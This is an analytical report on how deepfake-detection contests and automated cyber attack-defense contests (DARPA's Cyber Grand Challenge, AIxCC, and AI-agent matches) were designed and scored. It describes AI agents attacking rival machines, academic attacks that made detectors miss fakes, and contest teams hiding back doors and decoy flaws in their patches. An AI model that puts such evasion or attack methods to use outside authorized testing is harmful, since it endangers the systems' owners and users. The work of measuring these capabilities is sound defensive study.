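MediFor was more like an exam than a competition. Teams promised not to publicly compare their results with other teams', and the 2018 report identifies them only by code. Its scores come from images that the teams processed on their own computers. NIST also tested software on images it had withheld, but the report doesn't include those results, so the published scores may be somewhat inflated. After the program ended, NIST started a follow-on evaluation, OpenMFC, that was free and open to any organization in the world.

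### SemaFor: from altered pixels to false meaning

DARPA's next program, SemaFor, looked for errors of meaning as well as traces of editing. For example, a generated face may have mismatched earrings even if nothing is wrong with the individual pixels.

MediFor had already included a task of this kind, in which a system had to judge whether a photograph came from the event it was said to show, such as a particular hurricane, marathon or air show. If someone posts an untouched photograph of one hurricane as a picture of another, there is no editing to detect. In 2018, NIST paired 600 photographs with each of 12 events. Only two teams entered, and the better one had an AUC of 0.85.

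SemaFor also paid for public contests under the name AI FORCE, with new tasks every four weeks. In DARPA's *Challenge 1*, entrants had to tell AI-generated images from real ones, and a companion task was to identify which publicly available model had made each image. *Challenge 3* covered tracing the source of synthetic talking-head videos, and *Challenge 4* covered detecting synthetic audio.

The AI FORCE image contest treated a real photograph as real even if someone had edited it, as long as they had not used AI, whereas MediFor would have counted the edited photograph as a forgery. A perfect MediFor detector would therefore have raised false alarms in AI FORCE, and a perfect AI FORCE detector would have missed most of MediFor's forgeries. A claim such as "detectors catch 80% of fakes" can't be interpreted without the organizers' definition of a fake.

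### How Facebook made its deepfakes

Facebook announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge in September 2019, together with Microsoft, the nonprofit Partnership on AI and researchers from eight universities. The contest opened that December with $1 million in prizes and closed at the end of March 2020.

Facebook filmed 3,426 paid actors who had agreed to let it alter their faces, and used 960 of them in the finished collection. Dolhansky and colleagues, who built the collection, wanted the actors' consent because many earlier collections used people who had never given it. Entrants received 119,154 ten-second clips to train on, of which 100,000 were fake. The test clips that Facebook made brought the collection to 128,154 clips.

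Facebook set out to imitate typical forgers, not the best ones. It made most of the fakes with the kind of face-swapping software that people can download, because most deepfakes in circulation were made that way. It also used some cruder methods to represent forgers who make little effort.

Facebook (now Meta) also altered about 79% of the test clips it made, for example with blur, noise, a lower resolution or images drifting across the screen. Its official announcement, *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), says these changes were meant to mimic what forgers might do to fool detectors. But Facebook applied them at random. Among the objects laid over the picture, a flower crown that covered part of the forehead confused detectors most, while a dog mask over the nose and mouth was among the easiest to handle. Dolhansky and colleagues found this surprising. A forger who could test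 the detectors would have found this weakness quickly and used it in every clip.

Meta counts 2,114 participants, who submitted 35,109 models (Dolhansky and colleagues call them 2,114 teams). Each team could enter two models for the final ranking on the 10,000 hidden clips. The actors in the half that did not come from the internet appeared nowhere else in the data. The formula for log loss, which decided the ranking, is

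$$\text{log loss}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the detector gave to the right answer for clip $i$. About 40% of the final entries scored worse than 0.69, the score a detector would get by answering "50%" for every clip.

### What the 65.18% measured

The top model on the contest's public leaderboard scored 82.56%. The winner on the hidden clips, a model by the engineer Selim Seferbekov, scored 65.18% and had been fourth on the public leaderboard. The models that came second to fifth on the hidden clips had been 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th.

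Facebook's official pages describe the percentages in two different ways. Meta's announcement calls them accuracy, which would be the share of clips the detector judged correctly. The page where Facebook distributes the data gives the same numbers as average precision, which is the share of flagged clips that are really fake, averaged over all the detector's possible settings. Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge*, a trade report from June 2020, treats the 65% as accuracy.

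The 65% figure doesn't fit the other results as either average precision or accuracy. The best models had an average precision of 75.3% on the internet clips alone, which were the harder half, so 65% would be oddly low for the whole set. The winner's log loss of 0.198 on Facebook's own clips suggests that it got roughly nine in ten of them right. For its overall accuracy to be 65%, it would have had to get only about 40% of the internet clips right, well below chance.

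The winner's log loss on the whole hidden set was 0.42798, and

$$e^{-0.42798}=0.6518$$

Someone at Facebook almost certainly converted the log loss into a percentage, since the figures match to four digits. The percentage is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the detector gave to the right answer, so a detector that always answers "50%" gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. By the same conversion, the 82.56% on the public leaderboard corresponds to a log loss of about 0.192. Meta's statement that no participant reached 70% accuracy is true of this measure, but the winner probably judged more than 65% of the clips correctly.

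### Where the drop came from

Dolhansky and colleagues report separate log losses for the two halves of the hidden set. Converting these in the same way shows how much each half contributed to the 17-point drop.

| Team | Public rank | Final rank | Score on Facebook's clips | Score on internet clips | Score on all hidden clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 1 | 82.0% | 51.7% | 65.2% |
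| WM | 37 | 2 | 83.6% | 50.6% | 65.2% |
| NtechLab | 6 | 3 | 84.3% | 49.5% | 64.8% |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 4 | 82.8% | 50.5% | 64.7% |
| The Medics | 17 | 5 | 80.6% | 51.6% | 64.6% |

On Facebook's hidden clips, the five winners did about as well as the best model on the public leaderboard, even though these clips had new actors and some new disturbances. Almost all of the drop in performance came from the internet clips, where none of the five did much better than a detector that always answers "50%".

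The top ten models on the hidden set all scored between 63.7% and 65.2%, so tiny differences decided the places and the reshuffling of the ranks was less dramatic than it looks. Among the five winners, NtechLab was best on Facebook's clips and worst on the internet clips, which suggests that the public leaderboard partly rewarded skill at detecting fakes made with Facebook's methods.

Dolhansky and colleagues concluded from the contest that a model trained only on their data can work on deepfakes in circulation. Their evidence is that the best models had an AUC of 0.734 on the internet clips, and that models that did well on Facebook's clips tended to do well on these too. The contest is usually read less hopefully, as showing that detectors fail on fakes they have not seen.

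The two readings differ because they apply different measures to the same clips. AUC depends only on the order in which a detector ranks the clips, while log loss also penalizes misplaced confidence. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence adds 4.6 to the sum, nearly as much as seven answers of "50%". The detectors ranked the internet clips fairly well but were far too confident about them. Adjusting their confidence would have improved their log loss without making them any better at telling fakes from genuine videos.

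So the detectors did learn something that carries over, but how useful it is depends on how rare fakes are. When the winner's model flagged only its most suspicious internet clips, enough to catch 10% of the fakes, 98% of the flagged clips were fake. If half of the 5,000 internet clips were fake, as in the hidden set overall, the model caught about 250 fakes and wrongly flagged about five genuine clips. To catch 90% of the fakes, it would have had to flag about 77% of the genuine clips as well.

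Dolhansky and colleagues point out that fakes are much rarer outside the contest, perhaps fewer than one video in a million. They propose a weighted precision, which is the share of flags that would be right if genuine videos were $\alpha$ times more common than in the test:

$$wP=\frac{TP}{TP+\alpha\,FP}$$

$TP$ is the number of fakes caught and $FP$ the number of false alarms. With $\alpha=100$, the value they used, the winning model would raise 500 false alarms while catching 250 fakes, so two out of three flags would be wrong. The model could still help someone who already has a reason to suspect a video. If it screened every upload, though, most of the videos it flagged would be genuine.

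### Unfamiliar fakes and deliberate evasion

Lower scores on unfamiliar clips are evidence of a weakness in the defenders' tools. They show that detectors partly learn the habits of the people who made the training data, which a leaderboard built on the same kind of data will not reveal. A company that bought a detector because of its public score would have found that it performed worse than expected.

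Some of the fall in detector performance may have had nothing to do with fakes. Facebook added makeup tutorials, paintings and other genuine material that it expected to confuse detectors, and the published scores do not separate missed fakes from false alarms. False alarms were the main problem for walk_at_zoo's detector in the 2022 DeepFake Game Competition.

The fall in scores is much weaker evidence about attackers. The makers of the internet fakes had no access to the contest's detectors, and many of them probably just wanted to entertain. Their videos got past the detectors because they were different, which took no extra effort. The contest cannot show how much further the scores would fall if a forger tried to evade the detectors, or how long that would take. It also cannot show how quickly the defenders could have recovered by training on a few of the new fakes, as they could in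 contests where the two sides take turns.

The one deliberate attack came after the prizes. Meta reports that academic partners from Oxford, Munich and Singapore tried to trick the winning models before Facebook released the models' code. They found ways to make the models miss fakes and flag genuine videos. This was a useful check, but it did not affect the ranking, so entrants had no reason to prepare for it.

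The contest also did not account for how much computing each side used, but Dolhansky and colleagues give enough figures for a rough estimate. The main face-swapping method needed about a day on one graphics processor to learn a pair of faces. Most of the entered detectors took about 3.6 seconds per clip on one graphics processor, so they could check 24,000 clips in a day. But a platform has to check every clip, and if one in a million is fake, it uses about 42 processor-days for each fake. At those rates the defender uses about 40 times as much computing as the forger, not counting the work of reviewing false alarms. The ratio would be much lower for a news agency that checks only a few suspicious clips a day.

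Organizers can make their forgeries harder to detect without inviting forgers to compete. *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (2025) recommends testing detectors against techniques for hiding traces of forgery and against the ordinary processing that platforms apply to uploads. It also recommends ranking detectors by their worst result across these conditions, because averages can make very different detectors look alike.

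If Facebook had ranked its five winners by their score on the worse of the two test halves, Seferbekov would still have come first, but The Medics would have moved from fifth to second and NtechLab from third to last. Such a ranking covers only the conditions on the organizers' list, and MediFor's arithmetic shows that any such list must be short.

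## Contests in which automated systems attack each other live

In attack-defense capture the flag, every entrant attacks and defends at the same time, whereas forgers in Facebook's and DARPA's detector contests could not react to the detectors. Machines have been able to play without people since 2016, first as purpose-built hacking systems and more recently as AI agents.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge final

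More than 100 teams registered for DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, where first prize was $2 million. The teams could not intervene once the game began. According to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an online archive of the event, the systems played 96 rounds in just over nine hours.

The organizers wrote all the software for the contest, including a simple operating system that gave programs only seven basic functions and no permanent storage. Many members of Team Shellphish, whose system came third, think this simplicity was the main reason the contest was possible (*Cyber Grand Shellphish*, 2017).

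Over the day, the organizers put 82 programs into play, usually 15 at a time. Price and colleagues explain that each program's author had to supply a working attack for every flaw planted in it. A strong enough attacker could therefore have broken all 82.

### When a repair costs more than it saves

The organizers multiplied availability, security and evaluation together and then by 100, so a system could earn up to 400 points per program each round. A system that did not change a program and launched no attacks got 200 points if no rival broke the program and 100 if one did. A system that repaired a program got no points for that program for one round.

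Suppose a program has ten rounds left and the system isn't attacking anyone. If no rival can break the program, leaving it alone earns 2,000 points and repairing it earns 1,800. If a rival would break it in every round, leaving it alone earns only 1,000, and a good repair still earns 1,800. In general, if rivals would otherwise break the program in $k$ of the remaining rounds, a perfect repair changes the score by

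$$100k-200$$

The repair raises the system's score only if it prevents break-ins in more than two rounds. If the repair also slows the program enough to cut its availability by a tenth, the system loses another 180 points over the nine rounds, and the repair has to prevent break-ins in at least four rounds. A system that is successfully attacking all six rivals on the same program loses up to 400 points for a round of downtime, because it can't attack them during that round either.

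Repairing a program caused proportionally more downtime in the contest than it does outside. A program stayed in play for about 17 rounds on average, so one round of downtime was 6% of that time. A company that restarts a server to install a patch loses a far smaller share of the server's running time, although it also has to test the patch and find someone to install it.

### What the systems broke and repaired

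The competing systems broke only 20 of the 82 programs. According to Chris Eagle, one of the organizers, at least five of those 20 contained flaws nobody had planted (quoted in Stortz 2017, *DARPA CGC Recap*). The systems were better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Mechanical Phish, Team Shellphish's entry, found crashes that looked exploitable in more than 40 programs but produced working attacks on only 15, partly because of errors in its own code.

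The seven systems repaired far more programs than they broke into. Communications of the ACM reports that they wrote 421 replacement programs. The table combines the final scores with Team Shellphish's counts. A program-round is one program in one round.

| System | Final score | Programs it broke | Its own programs that rivals broke | Program-rounds in which rivals broke in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
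| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 16 | 160 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 14 | 61 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 | 68 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 15 | 87 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 16 | 104 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 18 | 189 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 17 | 127 |

Team Shellphish's system, Mechanical Phish, broke the most programs and had the fewest of its own broken, yet it came third. Systems had found crashes in about 70% of the programs in the qualifying round, so the team expected rivals to break a similar share and told Mechanical Phish to repair nearly everything.

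Mechanical Phish produced repairs for 78 programs and had to withdraw 17 of them, ten because the repair broke the program and seven because it slowed the program too much. The team puts the cost of downtime alone at about 17,000 points. It recalculated its score under other strategies:

| Strategy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Repair nearly everything (what it did) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Attack, but never repair | 267,065 | 2nd |
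| Repair a program only after attacking rivals through it | 271,506 | 1st |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | 3rd |

The repairs prevented break-ins worth at least about 4,400 points. Without the repairs, the team would have avoided losing 17,000 points to downtime but finished only 12,613 points higher.

### The system that did nothing

A security researcher writing as fuzzyll (2016) independently analyzed DARPA's raw data in *the only winning move* and calculated that a system that did nothing would have scored 258,500 and also come third, winning $750,000. Team Shellphish's estimate differs because it assumed that once anyone had broken a program, the idle system would lose points on it in every later round, whereas fuzzyll counted only rounds in which an attack actually worked on some team.

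Both estimates assume that an attack that worked on one system would have worked on the idle one. They may be too high, since some attacks could have failed against every repaired version of a program but worked on the unrepaired original. Team Shellphish thinks this was rare, because Mayhem repaired only ten programs and so left attackers an unrepaired version of nearly every program.

The raw data also show how much a good defense could have gained. The final had 1,422 program-rounds, and at least one attack succeeded in 259 of them. The idle system would have earned 284,400 points if nobody had attacked, but it lost 25,900 of them to attacks. A defender that flawlessly repaired all 82 programs before anyone attacked them would have lost 16,400 points to downtime, beating the idle system by only 9,500. A defender that flawlessly repaired just the 20 programs that rivals went on to break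 would have lost 4,000 and finished with 280,400, enough to win the tournament without attacking anyone.

In the qualifying round, the organizers tested every repair against their own attacks, and a system that returned the flawed program unchanged scored zero. In the final, they counted only attacks by rivals, because they expected their own attacks to stop working once the systems had changed the programs. A flaw that no rival could exploit therefore did not lower a system's score, and rivals could not exploit most of the flaws.

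Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* warns against blaming the designers, because the idle system's third place depended on the scores teams happened to achieve. In fuzzyll's view, the result reflects how hard the problem was and how incomplete the systems were. Price and colleagues accept that repairing a program only after an attack would have scored higher. They suggest that using their own attacks in the final might have given teams more reason to defend.

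DARPA was more hopeful. In its *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), program manager Mike Walker called the final "clear proof of principle" that fast, large-scale automated defense is possible. The claim holds because the systems repaired unfamiliar software without human help, but the scores do not show that these repairs were worth making.

### How Mayhem won after it stalled

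ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, built Mayhem. Brumley (2018), the company's chief executive, explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that Mayhem measured how much each repair slowed a program. If the slowdown was about 5% or more, Mayhem might keep the flawed original unless it inferred that someone was attacking. According to TechBeacon, no other system weighed the risk of a repair against its effect on performance.

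Mayhem stopped attacking successfully partway through the game, capturing its last flag in round 49. According to DARPA's event log (2016), ForAllSecure told the organizers more than six hours into the game that its system should have been attacking every rival in every round but apparently was not. The staff found that Mayhem was submitting attacks labeled with invalid program numbers. The log points to a malfunction, and fuzzyll says the system was taking too long to receive data, though TechBeacon suggested that Mayhem might have stopped attacking deliberately to avoid risk.

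The round-by-round scores show why this did not cost Mayhem first place:

| System | First 50 rounds | Last 46 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 145,014 | 125,028 |
| Xandra | 135,470 | 126,566 |
| Mechanical Phish | 131,544 | 122,908 |
| Idle system (fuzzyll's estimate) | 133,200 | 125,300 |

Mayhem earned its lead in the first half. In the second half, it scored almost exactly what a system that did nothing would have scored, and only Xandra did better. The other five systems kept attacking and repairing, and would have earned more by stopping. Rubeus had already lost ground in the first half. In round 27, it scored 744 points, while an idle system would have scored 2,800. TechBeacon attributes Rubeus's fall to fourth place to a repair that hurt the performance of the system it was meant to protect.

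The exact totals make the lower places look more certain than they are. Even before any team could install a repair, teams got different availability scores for identical programs, with a gap of 1.6 percentage points between the luckiest and the unluckiest team. Shellphish, the unluckiest, calculated that swapping the two teams' luck would make up a gap of 3.2%. That is more than the gap between second and third place, but the swap would not have changed the winner.

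### How much the live opponent mattered

Across the seven systems, rivals broke in during about 8% of program-rounds. The rate for the idle system would have been 18%. These rates are the final's closest measure of Garfinkel and Dafoe's $F$, the attacker's chance of success. They favor the defenders, but mostly because the attackers were weak, since every program had a flaw that its author could exploit. Better attackers might have produced the opposite result against the same defenders.

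The systems made little use of their chance to search rivals' repaired programs for remaining flaws. Team Shellphish avoided running its more thorough analysis on rivals' programs because a rival could include code that crashed or slowed the analysis tools. The team knew of nobody who did. Price and colleagues found no case in which a team exploited a flaw that a rival's repair had accidentally created.

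The teams adapted to each other with tricks. One team put a decoy flaw in most of its repaired programs. The flaw was easy to find but unreachable on the contest's own machines, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Others hid back doors in their repairs in case a rival copied them, though no rival did. One team's attacks also tied up the victim's processor after they had scored, which could lower the victim's availability on other programs. A contest with prepared attacks would not have tested for any of these tactics.

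### Mayhem against human teams

The next day, Mayhem entered the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, against 14 of the best human teams. Walker had predicted in DARPA's results announcement (2016) that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking". Mayhem finished last with 72,047 points, behind the 14th-placed team with 73,368. The winners, a Carnegie Mellon team that Brumley also advised, scored 113,555. Brumley says that Mayhem was ahead of some teams on two of the three days.

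LegitBS, which organized the human contest, reports in *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* that teams in both contests lost a round of service when they repaired a program. The human teams therefore faced a similar trade-off.

Brumley thinks that people are better at intuition and at inventing new kinds of attack, while machines have precision and scale. In an earlier study, his group used Mayhem to search 37,391 programs, at an average cost of $21 per working exploit. He contrasts this with a hacker who earned $145,000 for three exploits at a 2016 contest. The comparison favors the machine too much, because the hacker broke into the newest versions of three leading web browsers, which their makers had spent heavily to protect. But it does show that machines could already attack the weakest targets cheaply, and an attacker with many possible victims might use them that way.

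### AI agents in 15-minute matches

DARPA's next software contest after the Cyber Grand Challenge, AIxCC, had no live attacks. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) brought them back in *Cybersecurity AI*, using language models. They ran 23 two-team matches on a platform operated by Hack The Box. Each of the 46 teams had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both running on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025.

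The two teams in each 15-minute match received identical flawed machines. Defending agents had the password that gave full control of their own machine, while attacking agents had only the network address of the rival machine. A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping its own services available.

Defending agents patched at least one flaw in 25 of 46 cases (54.3%), and attacking agents got into the rival's machine in 13 (28.3%). If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would be unlikely ($p=0.0193$). But the defenders' lead depended on what counted as success:

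| What had to happen | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| The attacker got in | 28.3% |
| The defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| The defender patched a flaw and all services stayed available | 23.9% |
| The defender also kept the rival out for the whole match | 15.2% |

Under the stricter definitions, attackers succeeded slightly more often than defenders, but neither difference was statistically significant. Balassone and colleagues describe this as near-parity and as a counterpoint to claims that AI favors attackers. The sample of 46 teams on each side is too small to support that conclusion. When services had to stay available, the data were consistent with anything from a 22-percentage-point lead for attackers to a 14-point lead for defenders.

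Twelve matches ended in draws, most often because neither team captured a flag or damaged its own services. The other 11 matches had a winner, and the study reports that three of those wins came from capturing flags. In two of those three, both teams captured the same flags and the winner was ahead only because its services stayed up longer, so flags decided one match and availability decided ten. In seven of those ten, the winner never got into the loser's machine, so the loser had probably damaged its own services. Defending agents often changed settings that had nothing to do with a flaw, which reduced their services' availability.

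The match table also shows that a patch was weak evidence that a machine was secure. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched something (32%) and 5 of the 21 others (24%). The numbers are small, and some machines may have been easier both to attack and to patch. But a defender could get credit for a patch made after the attacker was inside, or for closing a hole the attacker was not using.

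### Testing the 2025 study

The study compared attack and defense with a test that treats all 92 outcomes as independent, although each team produced one of each. Balassone and colleagues call this choice conservative, meaning that it makes a false positive less likely. Let $a$ be 1 if a team's attacker got in and $d$ be 1 if its defender patched a flaw. With $n$ teams, the uncertainty in the difference between the two rates is

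$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d-\bar a)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)+\operatorname{Var}(a)-2\operatorname{Cov}(a,d)}{n}$$

Ignoring the last term overstates the uncertainty only if the term is positive, meaning that teams that attack well also tend to patch well. If they tended to patch poorly instead, the test would overstate the evidence.

In these matches, the link between patching and gaining access was positive but weak. Eight teams did both, 17 only patched, five only gained access and 16 did neither. A paired test, which compares the 17 with the five, gives $p=0.017$, close to the published figure, so the choice of test made little difference.

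A more serious problem is that both teams in a match worked on the same kind of machine, and four machines appeared in two matches each. Treating each match as one observation gives a $p$ of about 0.03, and treating matches on the same machine as one observation gives about 0.06. The defenders' lead in patching is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than 46 independent teams would provide.

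Several features of the design could have tilted the comparison:

- The 15-minute limit hurt attackers, who had to go through several steps in order. Six of the 46 captured the first flag, and only one gained full control of a machine.
- Defenders had full access from the first second. Real defenders have this advantage too, but they usually can't change a live system without testing or permission.
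- The researchers did not randomize the order in which they launched the agents, and the difficulty of the machines varied without control.
- People sometimes stepped in to redirect the agents, so the matches were not fully automated.

Two of the seven researchers, including the lead author, work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the study concludes that defenders should quickly adopt AI tools of this kind. The researchers acknowledge most of the design's limits. Hack The Box closed the platform in June 2025, so nobody can repeat the matches under the same conditions.

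The study reports costs, which most contests do not. The model cost an average of about $4 to $5 per team per match, but this figure combines attack and defense, so it does not show which was cheaper.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which set attacking and defending agents against each other, counts a defense as fake if the attack failed only because the patch broke the service.

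### Teams that share what they know

Alias Robotics has run two further studies of this kind. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, found that models answered about 70% of security knowledge questions correctly but succeeded in only 20% to 40% of attack-defense scenarios. Results in those scenarios varied by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on how well the model suited the software that ran it. A score from one model and one software setup, such as the pairing in the 23 matches, is therefore a poor guide to what AI agents can do in general.

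In the other study, a program used the agents' own logs to map possible attack routes and game theory to advise the agents on what to do next. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested a team whose attacker and defender shared one map. This team won 52.4% of its matches and lost 28.6% against a team without the advice. It won 55% and lost 15% against a team whose attacker and defender had separate maps.

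These percentages would fit 11 wins to 6 in 21 matches and 11 wins to 3 in 20. If so, the first result could easily be chance, and the second is borderline. The idea is plausible, though, because an attacker that finds a flaw in the rival's machine has also found one in its own side's identical copy. Outside a contest, the two sides rarely run the same software, so a defender would gain this benefit only by attacking its own systems.

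### Claude in contests for people

During 2025, Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven contests designed mainly for people. Two were rounds of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams keep a company-like network running while the organizers attack it. In these two, Claude had to defend against human attackers who could adapt to it.

Claude came 10th of 28 teams in an eight-hour qualifier in February and 6th of 9 in a two-day regional round in March. Conditions differed for Claude and the students in both rounds, so their placings are not directly comparable. In the qualifier, the attackers attacked Claude less aggressively than they attacked the human teams. In the regional round, the students had to protect physical equipment such as security cameras, and Claude did not. Anthropic says that Claude nonetheless kept its services running through attacks that hit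 some human teams harder.

The other five contests were sets of puzzles without live opponents. Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges in a contest for high-school students, placing in the top 3%, and 19 of 20 in a contest between AI systems and people. It solved none in two of the hardest contests, including the qualifier for DEF CON. In a contest for technology companies, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

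Solving easy problems quickly and then stalling hurts a defender more than an attacker, because an attacker with many targets can take the easy ones and move on, while a defender has to keep one network running until the end. Claude had trouble working for that long. It could hold only a limited amount of text in memory and had to keep writing summaries for itself. On one server, an animated aquarium filled that memory each time Claude logged in, and Claude forgot what it had been trying to do. In the qualifier, it eventually drifted into philosophical musings and stopped working.

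The 15-minute matches could not have revealed this weakness. The time limit hindered attackers who needed several steps, but it also meant that defenders did not have to stay vigilant for long periods, as real defense requires. It is hard to say which side a longer match would help.

Anthropic expects AI to make defense harder in the near term, because it automates simple attacks and an attacker needs to succeed only once. That argument doesn't rest on Claude's contest placings, which compare it only with other defenders or other puzzle solvers, not with an attacker of the same ability.

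### Newer models

These results are from 2025 models, and the best models have since improved a great deal. In August 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that teams using AI were faster in Hack The Box's contests, although the top human team still solved more challenges. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that by December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network the UK AI Security Institute had built for testing attacks.

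Those tests measure only attack, as does *ExploitGym* (2026), in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned 157 known flaws into working attacks within a two-hour limit. Substantially fewer attacks worked when the researchers switched on standard protections, though some still did. An attack score measured with the protections off therefore overstates what an attacker could do to a well-run system.

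Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested AI agents on both attack and defense. They gave the agents five pieces of software with flaws whose details were not public, so that a model could not have learned the answers in training. Agents had up to three hours either to attack the software or to repair it without breaking its functions. The researchers scored each result from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

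Repair scored higher than attack on two of the five pieces of software and lower on the other three. On average, attack was ahead by 0.16. The model mattered at least as much as the software:

| Model | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| GPT models through OpenAI's security-access program | 0.13 | 0.20 |
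| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Repair scores were all fairly low, while attack scores ranged from almost nothing to 0.60, so which score was higher depended mostly on how well the model attacked. Attack and repair are also scored on different criteria, so the gap between the scores is only a rough measure of which is ahead. In a separate set of cryptography tasks, the same comparison favored repair.

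Heldt and colleagues also compared two OpenAI models in the same agent software on 209 flaws that were already public. GPT-5.3-Codex successfully attacked 161 and repaired 175, while the more recent GPT-5.5 successfully attacked 201 and repaired 178. The newer model therefore helped the attacker more than the defender, with 40 more successful attacks but only three more repairs. This is one pair of models, though, and their training data may have included published attacks on these flaws.

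The study's live experiment let an attacker read the defender's repair and try to get around it, which the systems of 2016 mostly could not or did not do. After the defender had stopped the first attack, another attack worked in 92 of 524 tests (18%). Many of those tests came from the same long matches, and some happened while the defender was still working, so 18% is not the failure rate of finished repairs. The result does show that a repair can stop the first attack and still leave the system open to another. A contest that checks each repair only against the attack that prompted it would count such a repair as a success.

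## AIxCC: finding and repairing planted flaws

DARPA's AIxCC tested repairs more strictly: its judges ran every team's crashing inputs, along with the organizers' own, against each patch. Trail of Bits, a security company that reached the final, explained in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) that this rule is meant to reward patches that remove the cause of a flaw over patches that only filter out one bad input.

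That rule was the closest the contest came to a fight between teams, because no entrant attacked another. AIxCC measured how well automated systems find and repair flaws, and the same systems did both.

### How the final worked

Forty-two teams entered, and seven advanced from the semifinal in August 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues. Their analysis used the organizers' database and discussions with all the finalists. Many of the researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, which won the contest, and others worked for Kudu Dynamics, which ran it.

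The final opened on June 26, 2025, and ran for about 143 hours. When it began, the organizers cut off each team's access to its own system. Each system could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. It could reach only the contest's servers, approved models, and the files it needed to build the software.

The organizers built 48 scored challenges from 24 real open-source projects. One project was curl, a data-transfer tool that handles billions of transfers a day, according to *AIxCC curl details* (2025) by curl's maintainer. The projects ranged in size from 16,000 lines of code to 4.9 million for Wireshark, a network analyzer.

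In 16 challenges, systems had 12 hours to look for flaws anywhere in the code. In the other 32, they had six hours to find flaws that a specific change to the code had introduced or exposed, as a developer would want to do before accepting the change. The challenges contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java code. The organizers wrote most of them by hand, modeling them on real past flaws, so that language models could not have learned the answers in training.

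DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defined a flaw as a bug that lets an input cause a crash through a harness the organizers supplied. Software can automatically check whether a reported flaw meets this definition, but the definition excludes any flaw that no harness reaches.

A patch earned three to six points and a proof of vulnerability one to two, with half the points for a last-minute entry. Systems also judged reports of possible flaws, some of them false, for up to one point each. A system that correctly linked a flaw with its patch and its report earned up to seven more points, and a wrong link could cost as many. The organizers then multiplied a team's points on each challenge by

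$$1-(1-r)^4$$

where $r$ is the share of the team's submissions on that challenge that were correct. A team with half of its submissions correct lost about 6% of its points, and a team with 40% correct lost 13%. Sending more proofs of the same flaw did not lower $r$, but sending surplus patches did.

### How many flaws the systems found and repaired

The seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Published percentages differ because DARPA corrected the total number of planted flaws from 70 to 63. The slides that program manager Andrew Carney showed at the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, list 70, so early press reports such as CyberScoop's gave rates of 77% found and 61% repaired. With the corrected total, the rates are 86% and 68%.

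Carney's slides list 28 projects and 53 challenges, while Zhang and colleagues list 24 projects and 48 challenges as scored. The other five challenges had no harness and did not count toward the score. The seven extra flaws were probably in those five, which would make 63 the fairer denominator.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 (63 scored flaws) | Final, 2025 (all 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 (86%) | 54 (77%) |
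| Planted flaws repaired | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 (68%) | 43 (61%) |
| Repaired, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% | 80% |

DARPA's corrected announcement still wrongly describes the 43 repairs as 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". They were 68% of the flaws planted and 80% of those identified. In the semifinal, the systems did repair 68% of the flaws they found (15 of 22). Between the two rounds, the systems got much better at finding flaws and somewhat better at repairing the ones they found.

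Better systems were only part of the reason. The final included only the seven best teams, and its organizers gave them far more freedom and money than teams had in the semifinal. The planted flaws were new and came from 24 projects, up from five in the semifinal.

The rules also changed between the two rounds. In the semifinal, a team could earn points for a patch only if its own system had proved that the flaw existed, which hurt teams that were good at repair but bad at search. The final dropped that condition. Carney's slides show the average time to a patch falling from two hours to 45 minutes, but the final also introduced a bonus for early submissions, which gave teams more reason to hurry.

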